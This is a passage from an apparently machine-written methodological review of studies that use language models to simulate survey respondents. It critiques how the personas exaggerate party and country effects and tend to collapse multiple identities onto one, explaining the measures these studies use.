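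The four remedies in the middle of the table each lower the correlation error but make the respondents less reliable. When sharpening restores reliability, the error becomes much larger than at the start, because nearly everyone in a party now gives that party's most typical answers. The life story had not given respondents stable views of their own.

In a panel survey, 8.1% of real answers crossed the scale's midpoint over ten days. When Qwen simulated the survey with the various remedies, the figure was between 14.9% and 18.1%. A researcher who used these simulated respondents to study persuasion would find about twice the real amount of opinion change before showing them any message.

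The diversity instruction reduced the spread of answers within each party in all seven combinations of model and survey, although it was meant to increase the spread. For Qwen on the op-ed survey, the spread fell from 91% to 84% of the human level. Perhaps "mixed views" led the model toward the middle of the scale for everybody. If so, the instruction lowers reliability at least partly by shrinking the differences between people, and it is slightly misleading to say that it adds noise.

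The argument about noise also fits Qwen much better than the other two models. With the six attributes alone, Gemma's personas reached 98% of human reliability. Raising the temperature lowered this only to 90% and had little effect on the correlation error. GPT repeated its answers more consistently than real people do. Unreliability seems to be a problem of particular models and of reading answers from their option probabilities. The problem with Gemma and GPT is that their simulated partisans consistently follow the party line.

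### Stable deviations from the party line

What real partisans have, and these personas lack, is lasting disagreement with their own side. A Democrat who dislikes environmental regulation will probably still dislike it next week. Bang and colleagues' proposed remedy, Latent-Predisposition Personas, writes such disagreements into the prompt. It works as follows:

1. Draw a level of political engagement for each persona. A quarter are highly engaged, 35% moderately and 40% hardly at all. One sentence states the level, for example that this person rarely follows politics and forms opinions issue by issue.
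2. Rate six basic values, among them tradition, security and personal success, as "not very", "somewhat" or "very" important. The ratings are random and independent of party, which gives people in different parties something in common.
3. For each issue, draw a random number that decides whether the persona's view is "somewhat" or "noticeably" more liberal or conservative than that of people with similar politics. Highly engaged personas get no deviations. Moderately engaged ones deviate on about half of all issues, and the least engaged on about 80%.
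4. Collect the model's probabilities for each option and sharpen them. The formula raises every probability to the power 1/0.15 and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a 60–40 split between two options becomes about 94–6.
5. Calibrate the answers. This moves them up or down the scale until the totals match published survey results, either for the whole public or for each party separately, while roughly preserving the order of the simulated people on each question.

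One of the resulting personas is a strong Democrat and a liberal who rarely follows politics. Compared with his political peers, he is noticeably more conservative on taxes, somewhat more conservative on climate and noticeably more liberal on banks. His age, gender, race, education, party and ideology are those of a real respondent, but his political engagement, values and deviations from his peers are random draws unrelated to that respondent's views.

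Making the least engaged people deviate most follows Converse, but making their deviations stable does not. Converse considered whether ordinary voters might have coherent but unusual sets of beliefs, and rejected the idea because their answers changed so much. Only about 13 people in 20 took the same side of an issue two years later, compared with the 10 expected from coin flips. He concluded that many had no real opinion on the question. Later political scientists attributed part of this instability to imprecise survey questions, and Bang and colleagues agree. Their op-ed survey provides a little evidence for this view. Reliability was 0.75 among independents and 0.65 among strong partisans, so the people with the weakest party ties were no less consistent. But weak partisanship is only a stand-in for low engagement, which none of the three surveys measured, and the ten-day interval between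 answers is much shorter than Converse's two years.

On the op-ed survey with Qwen, the new personas had a correlation error of 1.68 at 95% of human reliability. None of the other personas in the table above comes close on both measures. For a fairer comparison, Bang and colleagues estimated every method's error at the same reliability, 90% of the human level. Their method had the lowest error for both open models on all three surveys. With Qwen on the op-ed survey, its error was 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative and 1.10 for a second sample of real people, so it removed almost half of the avoidable error. Elsewhere, that share ranged from about a sixth for Gemma on the spending survey to two-thirds for Gemma on the General Social Survey.

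The effect on party is more mixed. When Bang and colleagues calibrated only to the totals for the whole public, the gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans on the op-ed survey fell from 1.60 to 1.12 times the human gap with Qwen, and from 1.94 to 1.15 times with Gemma. On the other two surveys, the same settings shrank the gap too much, to between 0.65 and 0.83 times the human gap. Calibrating to each party's totals fixes this, but the correct gap then comes from the survey data, which a researcher needs before starting.

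Most of the benefit seems to come from the stated deviations. Removing them raised the correlation error on the op-ed survey from 1.68 to 1.85 with Qwen and from 1.84 to 2.36 with Gemma. Replacing the political additions with random hobbies and daily routines gave errors of 2.10 with Qwen and 2.51 with Gemma, so a longer and more detailed persona is not enough. The parts with the most theory behind them contributed less. Tying the deviations to engagement improved reliability but slightly increased the correlation error. The value ratings improved Qwen's results and worsened Gemma's.

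The deviations also work only on issues that the prompt names. Bang and colleagues stated them for climate, banks and infrastructure but left out veterans' care and taxes. With Qwen, the correlations between the two omitted issues and everything else stayed at 1.53 times the human level, almost the same as without any deviations (1.55). The model did not generalize from a persona's breaks with the party on three issues to a possible break on a fourth. This makes the method hard to use for exploratory work, where a researcher may not know in advance which issues will matter.

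GPT-6.1-Sol instead applied a stated deviation to every question on that issue, which raised the correlations within an issue to about twice the human level. With calibration to each party's totals, the new personas did worse than the alternative (2.22 against 1.91). Gemma's personas became too stable, crossing the midpoint in 0.4% of cases, compared with 8.1% for real people.

The simulated respondents still overreact to what they read. In the framing experiment, a news story about an issue such as crime or health care shifted real people's answers on that issue by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. Qwen's ordinary personas shifted by 0.64, and the new ones by 0.39 to 0.48, depending on the later processing steps.

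The method weakens the effect of party by adding random disagreements, which are the same on average for every group. Even where it succeeds, it doesn't make race, age or education count for more. Differences between Black and white Democrats on same-sex marriage, for example, would have to come from the model's use of the race attribute, which the method doesn't change. Bang and colleagues say that they match the public as a whole, not individual people. Simulating individuals accurately probably requires information about those individuals. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) describes an experiment by Park and colleagues, who simulated 1,052 Americans and scored each simulation against how consistently the real person answered the same questions twice. Simulations built from interviews came close to that standard, and those with only demographic attributes did worse.

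## Political views and country in the General Social Survey and World Values Survey

Bang and colleagues measured the effect of party but not of the other attributes in their personas. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, used two surveys to examine several attributes, including political views, race, degree and country. For each attribute, they compared how much variation it explains in simulated answers and in real ones.

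Ten questions come from the General Social Survey, with 14,704 respondents interviewed between 2016 and 2024, and 16 come from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, with 91,774 respondents in 63 countries. The American personas list age, sex, race, highest degree, region, political views (on a scale from liberal to conservative) and party. The international personas list country, age group, sex, education and whether the person lives in a town or the countryside.

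The models are Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3. Each model answered in two formats, either choosing one option or giving a probability for every option, and Chen and colleagues ran each prompt twice. They simulated only about 100 respondents per question, but calculated the human figures from the full survey data.

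### The stereotyping index

Their main measure, the stereotyping index, is the attribute's variance share in the model's answers minus its share in real answers:

$$\Delta\eta^2 = \eta^2_{\text{model}} - \eta^2_{\text{human}}$$

Suppose a survey asks how much confidence people have in banks, with answers coded 1 for "a great deal", 2 for "only some" and 3 for "hardly any". The following figures are invented, and the two political groups are the same size.

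| | A great deal | Only some | Hardly any | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real liberals | 20% | 50% | 30% | 2.1 |
| Real conservatives | 30% | 50% | 20% | 1.9 |
| Simulated liberals | 0% | 40% | 60% | 2.6 |
| Simulated conservatives | 60% | 40% | 0% | 1.4 |

Among real people, each group's average is 0.1 from the overall average of 2, so the variance of the averages is 0.01. The variance of all the answers is 0.50, so η² is 0.01 / 0.50 = 0.02. In the simulation, each group's average is 0.6 from the overall average, so the variance of the averages is 0.36. The variance of all the answers is 0.60, so η² is 0.36 / 0.60 = 0.60. The index is 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58.

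The gap between the groups is six times too large here, but the variance share is 30 times too large, mostly because η² depends on the square of the gap. Reporting a thirty- or forty-fold exaggeration therefore makes the difference in opinion sound more exaggerated than it is. Subtracting the shares instead hides how large the error is relative to the real share. An index of 0.05 is a modest error for an attribute that explains 30% of real variation, but for one that explains 1.5%, it means the share has more than quadrupled.

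To calculate η², each answer needs a number, and some questions have no sensible numbering. One asks whether most people can be trusted, with the options "can be trusted", "can't be too careful" and "depends". For a check that needs no numbers, Chen and colleagues used Cramér's V:

$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N \times \min(r-1,\; c-1)}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of respondents, and $r$ and $c$ are the numbers of groups and answer options. $\chi^2$ compares the number of people in each group who chose each option with the number expected if group and answer were unrelated. It is the sum of the squared differences, each divided by the expected count. V runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. In the invented example, V is 0.14 for real people and 0.77 for simulated ones, so it also shows the exaggeration.

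### Extreme cases and much smaller medians

The General Social Survey asks whether it is much better for everyone if the man works outside the home and the woman takes care of the home and family. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in real answers and 60–69% in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, they explain about 1.5% of the variation in real answers and up to 67% in the models'. The share of real Americans with a great deal of confidence in banks ranges only from 13% to 24% across the seven political categories.

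The typical index is far smaller. The next table gives the median over all the question-attribute pairs that Chen and colleagues tested.

| Model | General Social Survey, one answer | General Social Survey, probabilities | World Values Survey, one answer | World Values Survey, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.048 | 0.059 | 0.087 | 0.056 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.081 | 0.104 | 0.107 | 0.103 |
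| Llama, 8 billion | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.030 | unusable |
| Llama, 70 billion | 0.051 | 0.031 | 0.136 | 0.054 |

The index for political views and banks is about 0.65, eight times Sonnet's median for single answers. The more capable model in each family does not do better, since its median is higher than the smaller model's wherever the table allows a comparison.

Chen and colleagues don't publish the index for each attribute separately, so there is no complete ranking of political views, race, degree, sex and region. They treated answers as numbers for only three of the ten American questions (on happiness, gender roles and banks), and they tested at most 12 pairs, which fits three questions and four attributes. Political views can account for only three of those pairs, and the one on gender roles is extreme, so most of the pairs in the lower half must involve other attributes. Political views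 are probably exaggerated most, but the published figures aren't enough to rank race, degree and sex.

Three questions are also a narrow basis for comparing attributes. The survey also asked about abortion, guns, marijuana and the death penalty, but Chen and colleagues left these questions out of the index because the answers are categories. This was unnecessary, since η² for a yes/no question is the same whichever two numbers represent the answers. They included these questions in the check with Cramér's V, where Sonnet's excess had a median of 0.152 and was statistically significant in 22 of 40 pairs.

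The personas also include a political party, which the index does not cover. Party is a good predictor of political views, so part of the effect attributed to political views may come from the party label. As with Bang and colleagues' personas, the figures show that politics has too much influence but not which political attribute is responsible.

### How much of the index could be chance

The small samples are a more serious problem for the medians. Even if an attribute has no effect at all, its groups will differ slightly by chance, and η² counts those differences as explained variation. The expected amount is

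$$\frac{k-1}{N-1}$$

for $k$ groups and $N$ respondents. With 99 simulated respondents, this is about 0.01 for sex, 0.02 for race, 0.04 for the survey's five levels of degree and 0.06 for the seven political categories. The human figures have almost no such error because they are based on thousands of people. A model that ignored political views completely could therefore get a positive index on a question where they don't matter to real people either.

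Running each prompt twice hardly helps, because the second run changed only 1.1% of Sonnet's single answers and 2.6% of Haiku's on the American questions. Cramér's V doesn't help either, because it is also too high in small samples. Chen and colleagues describe no correction for this error. They calculated confidence intervals by resampling the simulated respondents, but the resamples are as small as the original sample. The error is far too small to explain the results for gender roles and banks, but it could account for a good part of a median like Haiku's 0.048.

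The single-answer prompt probably raises the index as well. It tells the model to predict the answer "based only on this profile". As with votes, the model is most accurate if it always gives the most likely answer, which erases the differences between people who share a profile. Asking for probabilities avoids this, and it reduced the large Llama model's median on both surveys. But Sonnet's median stayed high, so the instruction can't be the whole explanation.

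Other evidence suggests that some attributes have too little effect. *Necessary for What?* (2026) tested whether eleven models reproduced real differences between groups on Pew questions. On questions about attitudes, the models reproduced 23% of the differences by age and 28% of those by education, compared with 82% and 75% for a human reference sample. On questions about people's circumstances, the models reproduced 59% of the age differences and 84% of the education differences. An attribute can therefore explain too much of the variation overall even when many of the real differences between its groups are missing or reversed.

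### Country in the World Values Survey

Country is the main grouping in the international survey, and Chen and colleagues report that nearly all 32 combinations of question and country were significantly exaggerated for three of the four models. But the survey has only 16 questions, so 32 combinations require two attributes. The second is presumably education, which appears in one of their examples. The medians for this survey therefore seem to mix country with education and leave out age and sex, which the personas also include.

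Chance is also especially likely to inflate the estimates for country. There were about 91 simulated respondents per question, so if the sample covered all 63 countries, each country had one or two. An attribute with no effect would then have an expected η² of 62/90, or 0.69. A high η² for country would mean little without a correction for this or a comparison with a sample of real respondents of the same size.

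The index only compares country's effect in the model with its effect in real people, so even a reliable index wouldn't show that country dominates age, sex and education. As with party, judging dominance also requires the simulated and real shares of the other attributes.

Among real people, country should have the most weight. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026) compared groups of real World Values Survey respondents that differed in only one attribute. They measured the difference between the groups' answers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

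| Attribute changed | Average difference between real groups |
|---|---|
| Country | 0.478 |
| Education | 0.288 |
| Income | 0.281 |
| Age | 0.272 |
| Gender | 0.214 |

Many of these groups must be small, and chance differences between small groups raise all five figures, so country's true lead is probably larger than the table shows. A simulation in which country had the greatest effect would be correct on that point, but it could still exaggerate the size of the effect.

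Which attribute matters most within a country depends on the country and the topic. *ACE-Align* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of gender, education, marital status and urban or rural residence in real World Values Survey answers. On economic values, gender had the largest effect in Australia and residence had the largest in India. On migration, education had the largest effect in Australia and residence again had the largest in India. A model that always gave education the most weight after country would be wrong for India on both topics.

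Country does not always have the most influence on simulated respondents, either. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) tested American and Saudi personas in a system called JEV and found that age changed the value profiles about as much as nationality did. Adding gender and age to personas that stated only country also reduced the national difference, from 96% to 85% in English and from 81% to 57% in Arabic. Country also has little influence in the much longer European personas that Suchecki and Florès used. Its influence evidently depends on what else the persona states.

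### Choosing a target group

Companies and campaigns often use surveys to decide which group to address. Chen and colleagues estimated what would happen if these organizations relied on simulated respondents instead. For each question and attribute, they calculated the share of each group that answered at the high end of the scale, identified the group with the largest share, and measured the gap between the largest and smallest shares.

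With Sonnet's single answers, the median gap was 2.3 times the real one on the General Social Survey and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey. Medians for the other models and formats ranged from 1.3 to 4.7 times. Sonnet also picked the wrong top group in 50% of American cases and 72% of international ones.

Chen and colleagues do not compare the 72% error rate with the rate for a sample of real respondents. With one or two people per country, such a sample would usually point to the wrong country too. The model was wrong in 23 of the 32 cases. If the cases are split evenly between country and education, at least seven of the errors concern education, where the groups are larger. A wrong choice also matters little when the real groups hardly differ. On confidence in banks, choosing the worst political group instead of the best would lose 11 percentage points.

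Inventing a division between groups that agree is a clearer failure. Chen and colleagues counted cases where the real gap was at most 10 points and the simulated gap was at least 25. This happened in 28% of international cases with Sonnet, and in 41% with Haiku and the large Llama model. In one example, respondents placed themselves on a scale from "government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone" to "people should provide for themselves". The gap between education levels was under 5 points among real people and 74 points in the simulation (confidence interval 60 to 86). Sampling error can't plausibly produce a gap that large, and a campaign that relied on the simulation would write separate messages for groups that agree.

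### Simple predictors with the same attributes

A model that gave each attribute the right weight should predict individual answers about as well as a statistical method that learns the weights from data. Chen and colleagues tested this with a lookup table, which finds real people with similar attributes and returns their most common answer. They also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates a separate weight for every attribute value on each question. Both methods learned from half of the real respondents and were tested on the other half.

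| Method | General Social Survey | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 58.9% | 38.8% |
| Best language model | 58.9% | 27.7% |
| Worst language model | 49.6% | 17.0% |

The regression reached 62.2% on the American questions, so the stated attributes contain information that the models did not use well. The lookup table had a large advantage because it could draw on thousands of real answers to the same question. A researcher asking a new question would have no such data, so the comparison does not show that a lookup table could replace the model in that case.

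Scoring by exact match also makes the international result look worse than it is, because 11 of the 16 questions use ten-point scales, where an answer of 7 counts as wrong if the person said 8. The best model's single answers were off by 1.83 points on average, and the lookup table's by 1.74. That difference is small, though the table always guesses the most common answer, which is not the best way to keep the average error low.

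These problems were almost invisible in the combined results. When the models returned probabilities, their combined answers to the American questions were very close to the real distribution, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.011 to 0.023. Exaggerated differences between liberals and conservatives can cancel out when their answers are combined.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared real and simulated people by their full sets of answers. They had six models answer 100 questions each from the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies as people with up to eight stated attributes. For each real person, they found the simulated person with the most similar answers. They then took the distance within which 95% of real people had a simulated match and divided it by the same distance measured between real people.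 A ratio of 1 means the simulation covers the population as well as another human sample would.

The language models scored 1.20 to 1.28 on the World Values Survey and 1.28 to 1.37 on the election survey. A program that drew each answer independently from the group's real distribution scored 1.16 and 1.25, even though each simulated person's answers were unrelated to each other. A statistical model that also reproduced the correlations between pairs of questions scored 1.04 and 1.09. Kumagae and Kaneko fitted both of these to the same groups they were simulating, which gave them a considerable advantage over the language models. When they were fitted to separate real respondents instead, the language models still did worse, except that the large Llama model nearly tied with the independent draws on the election survey.

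The results are grouped by the number of attributes in the persona, not by which attributes it included, so they can't show whether party outweighs religion or race. All the respondents were American, so the results don't support any conclusion about country either. On the World Values Survey, however, all six models did worse than independent draws even when the persona stated only residence in the United States. Too much weight on one attribute can't explain that result, because the persona had no other attributes.

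## Whether a model combines two identities or keeps one

Rennard and Xypolopoulos directly tested what happens when a persona gains a second attribute, which variance shares don't show. They gave models one attribute, then two, then three, and compared the answers.

They used seven attributes (age, gender, race, income, party, religion and education) with 31 values between them. For each persona, they told each model to distribute 1,000 hypothetical respondents of that kind across a question's options. They simulated only groups with at least 20 real respondents in the American Trends Panel, which left 405 pairs and 1,355 triples of values. Eight models produced 15.7 million answer distributions in the main experiment.

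### Steering and bias

The test uses two easily confused differences. Let $p_g$ be the real answer distribution of group $g$, $p_{pop}$ that of the whole population, and $\hat p_g$ the model's distribution for the group.

$$\text{steering: } s_g = p_g - p_{pop} \qquad\qquad \text{bias: } e_g = \hat p_g - p_g$$

A group's steering vector is the difference between its answers and the population's, with one number per answer option. The model's steering vector for the group is $\hat s_g = \hat p_g - \hat p_{pop}$, where $\hat p_g$ is the model's answer for the group and $\hat p_{pop}$ is its answer for an average American. The bias vector is the model's error for the group.

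On a question about worry over paying bills, real high earners differ from the population by 22 points. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, shifted its answers for high earners in roughly the right direction, but by 55 points. On a question about job worries, real Hispanic respondents differ from the population by 23 points, but the model's answers for them were exactly the same as those for the average American.

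### Errors as tracers

Different weightings of the two attributes can produce the same percentages, so Rennard and Xypolopoulos look at the model's errors. For example, a model might always put too many Black respondents on one option and too few Republicans on another. If it uses both attributes when it simulates Black Republicans, it should make both errors. If it ignores party, it should make only the error it makes for Black respondents.

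For each pair and question, they compare the error for the pair, $e_{AB}$, with two candidates. One is the sum $e_A + e_B$, and the other is whichever of $e_A$ and $e_B$ fits better. They measure fit by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_k u_k v_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k u_k^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_k v_k^2}}$$

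Here is an example with invented errors, in percentage points.

| | Agree | Unsure | Disagree | Cosine with the error for Black Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error for Black respondents | +10 | −10 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Error for Republicans | +5 | +5 | −10 | 0.26 |
| Sum of the two | +15 | −5 | −10 | 0.90 |
| Error for Black Republicans | +11 | −8 | −3 | |

The error for Black respondents alone fits better than the sum, so this case counts as a collapse onto race.

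With GPT-4o-mini, a single attribute won 78.4% of these comparisons. That percentage means little by itself, because the single attributes have two chances to win and the sum has only one. When the two errors point in nearly the same direction, random variation in the model's answers can determine which wins.

### Calibrating the win rate

To find out what 78.4% means, Rennard and Xypolopoulos created artificial cases in which they knew the answer. They ran one survey wave four times and used the differences between runs as a sample of the model's random variation, written η below. (They divided the differences by √2, because a difference between two runs contains the noise of both.) From GPT-4o-mini's measured single-attribute errors they then built pair errors of two kinds:

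$$e^*_{AB} = e_A + e_B + \eta \qquad \text{or} \qquad e^*_{AB} = e_{dom} + \eta$$

The first is a model that combines perfectly. The second keeps only the attribute with the larger error, $e_{dom}$. The single attribute won 40.3% of contests in the first case and 84.3% in the second, so the real result lies most of the way toward collapse:

$$\frac{78.4 - 40.3}{84.3 - 40.3} = \frac{38.1}{44.0} \approx 0.87$$

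On this index, 0 means perfect addition and 1 means pure collapse. The table gives each model's index, calibrated with that model's own random variation. This calibration changes GPT-4o-mini's value slightly, to 0.86.

| Model | Two attributes: single attribute wins | Index | Three attributes: full sum wins | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (two waves) | 79.1% | 0.90 | 8.9% | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (two waves) | 77.8% | 0.83 | 8.6% | 0.92 |
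| GPT-4o | 77.6% | 0.86 | not tested | |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.9% | 0.85 | 8.6% | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.4% | 0.86 | 7.8% | 0.98 |
| Mistral-7B | 81.2% | 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.97 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 75.3% | 0.84 | 9.2% | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | 0.95 | 10.0% | 0.94 |

The range is narrow even though the models differ greatly in size and quality. GPT-5.5 gave answers 34–38% closer to the real ones than GPT-4o-mini did on the same questions, but it was no better at combining attributes.

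With three attributes, the test compares the sum of the three single-attribute errors with six alternatives, namely each of those errors alone and the model's error for each pair. The sum would fit best in 67.2% of cases for a perfect combiner and in 6.6% for a collapsing model. For GPT-4o-mini it fitted best in 7.8%, which gives an index of (67.2 − 7.8) / (67.2 − 6.6) = 0.98. Across models, a pair fitted best in 52–66% of cases and a single attribute in about a third. Rennard and Xypolopoulos conclude that models have an "identity budget" of one to two attributes. Two may be an overestimate, since a model's answer for a pair already resembles its answer for one attribute.

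### How real groups combine

This assumes that the effects of two identities on real people's opinions are additive. If one couldn't predict Black Republicans' opinions from those of Black respondents and Republicans separately, a model's answers could differ from the sum of the two effects even if the model hadn't dropped either attribute.

Real people have no simulation error, so Rennard and Xypolopoulos ran the human version of the contest on steering vectors. The typical weights of 0.95 for real groups also describe steering. They are the medians of the α and β that best reproduce each combined group's steering vector:

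$$s_{AB} \approx \alpha s_A + \beta s_B$$

In the contest, the sum beat the better single attribute in 44.4% of 236,752 cases with at least 100 respondents. In a perfectly additive population of the same size, it would have done so in only 49.3% of cases, because sampling noise favors the single attributes. With at least 200 respondents, the sum won in 47.8% of cases, compared with 52.5% expected under perfect additivity.

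When the same cases were tested with GPT-4o-mini's own steering vectors, the sum won 9.3% of the time. Perfect addition would have won 29.7%. This ceiling is lower than the human one because the model's random variation is larger relative to its steering. This test is probably the best evidence in the study, because it compares the model's outputs only with each other and doesn't depend on how accurate they are. But it has no lower calibration point, so we can't convert 9.3% into an index like the one above.

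Real groups also differ more from the population when more attributes define them. After correction for sampling noise, their average squared distance from the population was 0.0082 for one attribute, 0.0147 for two and 0.0204 for three.

Medians can hide exceptions. *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*, a guide to a statistical method for studying inequalities between combined groups, gives the example of 384 groups in which simple addition explains all but one. The summary figures would look almost perfectly additive, but the exception could still be important. Among pairs of identities, one likely exception is the larger age gap among Republicans on illegal immigration, which perfect addition would miss. Addition is therefore a good standard for judging hundreds of pairs together, but it is riskier for any particular pair.

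### Changing the prompt

Asking for 1,000 people at once is unusual, and the format itself might cause the collapse. Rennard and Xypolopoulos repeated the two-attribute test in two other formats. In one, the model played a single person per call, and they combined the answers from many calls. In the other, they read the probabilities of the answer letters directly. In every combination of model and format they tried, the single attribute won between 75.3% and 83.4% of contests.

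The one-person format is a weaker test because each distribution came from only about ten simulated people. With that much noise, the single attribute would win 54.9% of contests under perfect addition and 79.1% under collapse, a much narrower gap than before. The observed rate of about 78% still corresponds to an index of about 0.95. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos doubled the number of people for Mistral-7B, the rate fell from 77.8% to 74.4% and the index from 0.95 to 0.86.

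They also told models explicitly to take both identities into account, or to reason step by step before answering.

| Instruction | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 79.4% | 79.7% |
| Combine both identities | 79.5% | 83.1% |
| Reason step by step | 79.0% | 85.5% |

Neither instruction helped. Haiku's higher rates might mean that it collapsed further, but the new instructions could also have changed how much its answers vary between runs, which affects the win rate. Presenting the task in neutral or first-person terms changed the rate by about two points at most.

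The attributes always appeared in the same order, so a model could have been keeping whichever came first. Reversing the order left the retained attribute unchanged in 76% of cases for Gemma and 88% for Haiku. Gemma kept the first-listed attribute 48% of the time in the original order and 52% in the reversed order, as expected if position didn't matter. Race and religion are among the attributes that models keep less often. These checks on wording and order covered two models and a single survey wave.

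Memorization could also explain collapse. Published tables show how Black respondents or Republicans answered Pew's questions, but rarely how Black Republicans did, so a model that had learned the tables might repeat one of them. If so, collapse should be most common where the model's single-attribute answers are most accurate. Rennard and Xypolopoulos split GPT-4o-mini's cases into thirds by accuracy and found nearly equal collapse rates of 78.5%, 78.0% and 78.7%.

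### How far the inference goes

The contests are very close. For GPT-4o-mini, the median cosine with the pair's error is 0.96 for the best single attribute and 0.94 for the sum, and in about a third of cases the two are within 0.01. The win rate of 78% includes many narrow wins, so it doesn't mean that the model dropped an attribute in 78% of cases. The calibration accounts for this because the artificial contests are just as close, but it has only two fixed points. An index of 0.87 shows that the model behaves much more like a collapsing model than like an additive one, but it isn't the share of personas that collapse.

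The cosines are all high because the errors have a large part in common. Even the error for an unrelated attribute, one that isn't in the persona at all, has a median cosine of 0.84 with the pair's error. Suppose a model overestimates agreement by 20 points for everybody. Its errors for Black respondents, Republicans and Black Republicans will each include those 20 points, but the sum will include 40. A model that combined attributes perfectly would then fail to match the sum. The correct prediction removes the duplicate:

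$$e_{AB} = e_A + e_B - e_{pop}$$

where $e_{pop}$ is the model's error for the average American. This isn't a small adjustment, because that error is 0.8 to 1.0 times as large as the error for a pair. With the corrected sum, GPT-4o-mini's single attributes won 73.6% of contests, and the calibration points moved to 35.5% and 83.1%. The index becomes (73.6 − 35.5) / (83.1 − 35.5) = 0.80. Across all the models, the corrected index runs from 0.80 to 0.95, so the main finding holds up.

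The shared error undermines another of their results even more. Rennard and Xypolopoulos also estimated weights for the models, as they had for real groups, and found that the two weights typically add up to about 1, compared with 1.83 for real people. They take this as a sign that a model's total weight is only enough for one identity. But the model weights describe errors, while the human weights describe steering. If the 20-point error in the example is much larger than everything else, the errors for the two single attributes and the pair are nearly identical, and the weights will add up to about 1 even in a model that combines the two identities perfectly.

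The split between the two weights has a similar problem. When the two errors pointed in clearly different directions, one attribute typically received 82% of the total weight. This is weaker evidence of collapse than it seems, because tracers only work for attributes that the model gets wrong. If the model shifts its answers for Republicans by exactly the right amount, party adds no error of its own, and the error for Black Republicans will equal the error for Black respondents even though the model used both attributes. The corrected contest and the comparison of steering vectors are safer evidence than the weights.

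The calibration also probably understates how often a truly additive model would lose. At two attributes, the artificial cases add random variation only to the pair's error, but in reality the two single-attribute errors also vary from run to run. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos doubled the noise, GPT-4o-mini's index fell to 0.74. Three independent errors of equal size add up to about 1.7 times one of them, a little less than double, so 0.74 is a reasonable guess at the low end for the index.

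"Collapse" also includes cases where the weaker attribute keeps some influence. In the invented example, the error for Black Republicans is exactly 0.95 times the error for Black respondents plus 0.3 times the error for Republicans. Party still has some influence, but the case counts as a collapse. If the two errors are equally large and at right angles, the weaker attribute can have up to 41% of the stronger one's weight and the case will still count as a collapse. Rennard and Xypolopoulos say in their methods section that they can't distinguish complete loss of an attribute from heavily lopsided weighting, but they make a stronger claim in their summary, where they write of representing "one identity at a time". They could narrow down which is happening by adding artificial cases with intermediate weights, such as 1 and 0.3.

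### Why other audits find simple addition

Some studies of personas with several attributes seem to find the opposite. Rahul and colleagues had models rate the personality, anxiety and depression of 10,000 fictional Indians, each described by six attributes. Across 13 open models, only 3.0% of 738 attribute pairs differed detectably from what adding the two attributes' separate effects would predict. *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) audited simulated mental health patients and found that four demographic attributes explained 70.3 percentage points of the variation between group averages, while interactions between pairs of those attributes explained 1.3.

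These results are compatible with collapse because "additive" means something different in each case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that race shifts a model's answers by 20 points alone but by only 2 points whenever the persona also states a party. Rahul and colleagues estimate each effect from complete personas, so they would find a 2-point race effect among both Republicans and Democrats and call it additive, with no way to detect that it had shrunk equally in both groups. Rennard and Xypolopoulos would compare the 2 points with the original 20 and find that the race effect had nearly disappeared.

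Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured this kind of loss by comparing how much a trait changed a model's preference between two answers when it appeared alone and when it was part of a long, detailed profile. In models without instruction training, the trait kept only 2–10% of its effect in the profile. Zhou and colleagues treat this as supporting evidence only, because the drop could come from the profile's length or the trait's position, and effects this small are sensitive to numerical rounding. Adding a long profile is also a much more extreme change than adding a second attribute.

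*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) also uses the word "collapse", but for its finding that the internal representations of different personas move closer together as the personas become more detailed. That could happen without any one attribute taking over.

### Why combining would barely improve accuracy

Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested whether a model that used both attributes would be more accurate. They started with the model's answer for the average American and added the shifts in its separate answers for Black respondents and for Republicans. They then did the same with the real survey distributions. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real two-attribute groups, in percentage points.

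| Model | Model's own answer for the pair | Sum of the model's single-attribute answers | Sum of real single-attribute answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.8 | 24.7 | 6.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.6 | 32.2 | 6.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.5 | 35.8 | 6.1 |

Adding up the model's own answers made them slightly worse because those answers were inaccurate to begin with. GPT-4o-mini is already off by 21.2 points when the persona has one attribute, and its estimates for the average American are also badly wrong. For example, it estimates that 5.1% of Americans would refuse to answer, when the actual figure is 0.7%. Combining two attributes correctly doesn't fix these errors, and it also adds the model's mistakes about each attribute.

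The 6.2-point distance is slightly too low, because Black Republicans are among both the Black respondents and the Republicans whose answers go into the sum. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos computed the sum from one half of the respondents and compared it with the answers of Black Republicans in the other half, the distance was 10.6 points. Two random halves of the same group differed by 13.4 points, so the sum was still about as close as the data allow.

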